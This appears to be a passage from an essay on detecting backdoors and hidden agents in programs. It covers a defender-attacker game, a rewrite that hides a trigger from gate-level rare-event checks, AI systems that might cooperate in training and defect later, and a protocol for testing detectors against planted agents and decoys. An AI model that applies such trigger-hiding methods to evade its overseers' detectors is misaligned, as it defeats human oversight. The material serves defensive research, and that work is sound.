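The rule works because a fraction 2^(−k) of all inputs reaches a leaf at depth k. If an input reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, f and f* disagree on it. If the trigger's leaf is at depth a in f and depth b in f*, such inputs make up at least 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed ε, so at least one of the two leaves is deep. A random trigger seldom reaches a deep leaf of f, so the deep leaf is nearly always in f*.

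This defence examines how the program computes its answer, as a structural detector would, but a similar check on logical formulas can fail. In an example by Thomas Read, f is "the last two bits are both 1", and f* differs from f only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1. One way to write f* includes this condition explicitly. With 50 bits, a random input meets it with probability 2⁻⁴⁹, so a defender who looks for rare events inside the formula would notice the trigger. But the attacker can rewrite f*, without using cryptography, so that every gate receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. The trigger then causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before checking it.

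The game is only a partial model of agent detection. The defender receives the input it must judge, whereas an agent detector may have to find the input that activates the agent. Christiano and colleagues gave the defender the input because Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 how to build backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the program alone. The game also requires f and f* to behave differently, so replacing a lookup table with an equivalent planner doesn't count as a backdoor. And f is only a reference point, so the defender can win even if f already contains an agent.

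Another limitation is that the trigger in the game is random. Christiano and colleagues are interested in AI systems that might cooperate in training and stop cooperating elsewhere, and such a system's trigger need not be random. They also distrust defences based on learning in this case, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. But a real defender may have more information than the defender in the game, such as a record of the system's training. In their circuit example, a defender with the original key could easily find the trigger.

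### A test with planted agents

A practical test can use the game's basic idea, in which one side builds programs and the other tries to classify them:

1. State the criterion and the adversary's budget in advance. The budget should limit the programs' length and running time, how rarely an agent may wake, and how many attempts the builders get. It should also state whether they can read the detector's code.
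2. Have the builders plant agents in programs and record where each one runs, when it is active and what its goal is.
3. For each planted agent, build a decoy with the same outputs but no agent, such as a lookup table in place of a planner. Include programs that store an agent's code without running it.
4. Develop the detector on some families of programs and test it on others. For example, a detector developed on corridors should face cellular automata and neural networks, not just longer corridors.
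5. Let the detector answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and report all three.
6. Show the builders the results and let them try again within the budget.

Decoys that produce the same outputs as an agent are a fair test only for structural criteria. Tests of behavioural criteria require decoys that act differently from the agent, such as a mouse that moves at random. Decoys must also be simple enough for their builders to be sure that the programs contain no agent.

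A detector's score can change considerably depending on how "unknown" answers are counted. Suppose the detector answers "yes" for 700 of 1,000 planted agents, "no" for 50 and "unknown" for 250. It finds 93% of the agents it gives a verdict on but only 70% of all the agents, and an adversary would try to build agents like the 30% it doesn't find.

Good results on a test with equal numbers of agents and decoys can also be misleading if agents are rare in the real search. Suppose one candidate in a million is an agent, and the detector finds 90% of agents but wrongly reports 0.1% of the other candidates. Among ten million candidates, it finds nine of the ten agents and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so each alarm has less than a 0.1% chance of being right.

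For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test on about 3.3 million decoys with no false alarms. No false alarms on 1,000 decoys is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%.

A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and checks only the first detector's alarms, about eight agents and ten false alarms remain, so 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if 100 of the original 10,000 false alarms are thermostats that trigger both detectors, that figure falls to about 7%.
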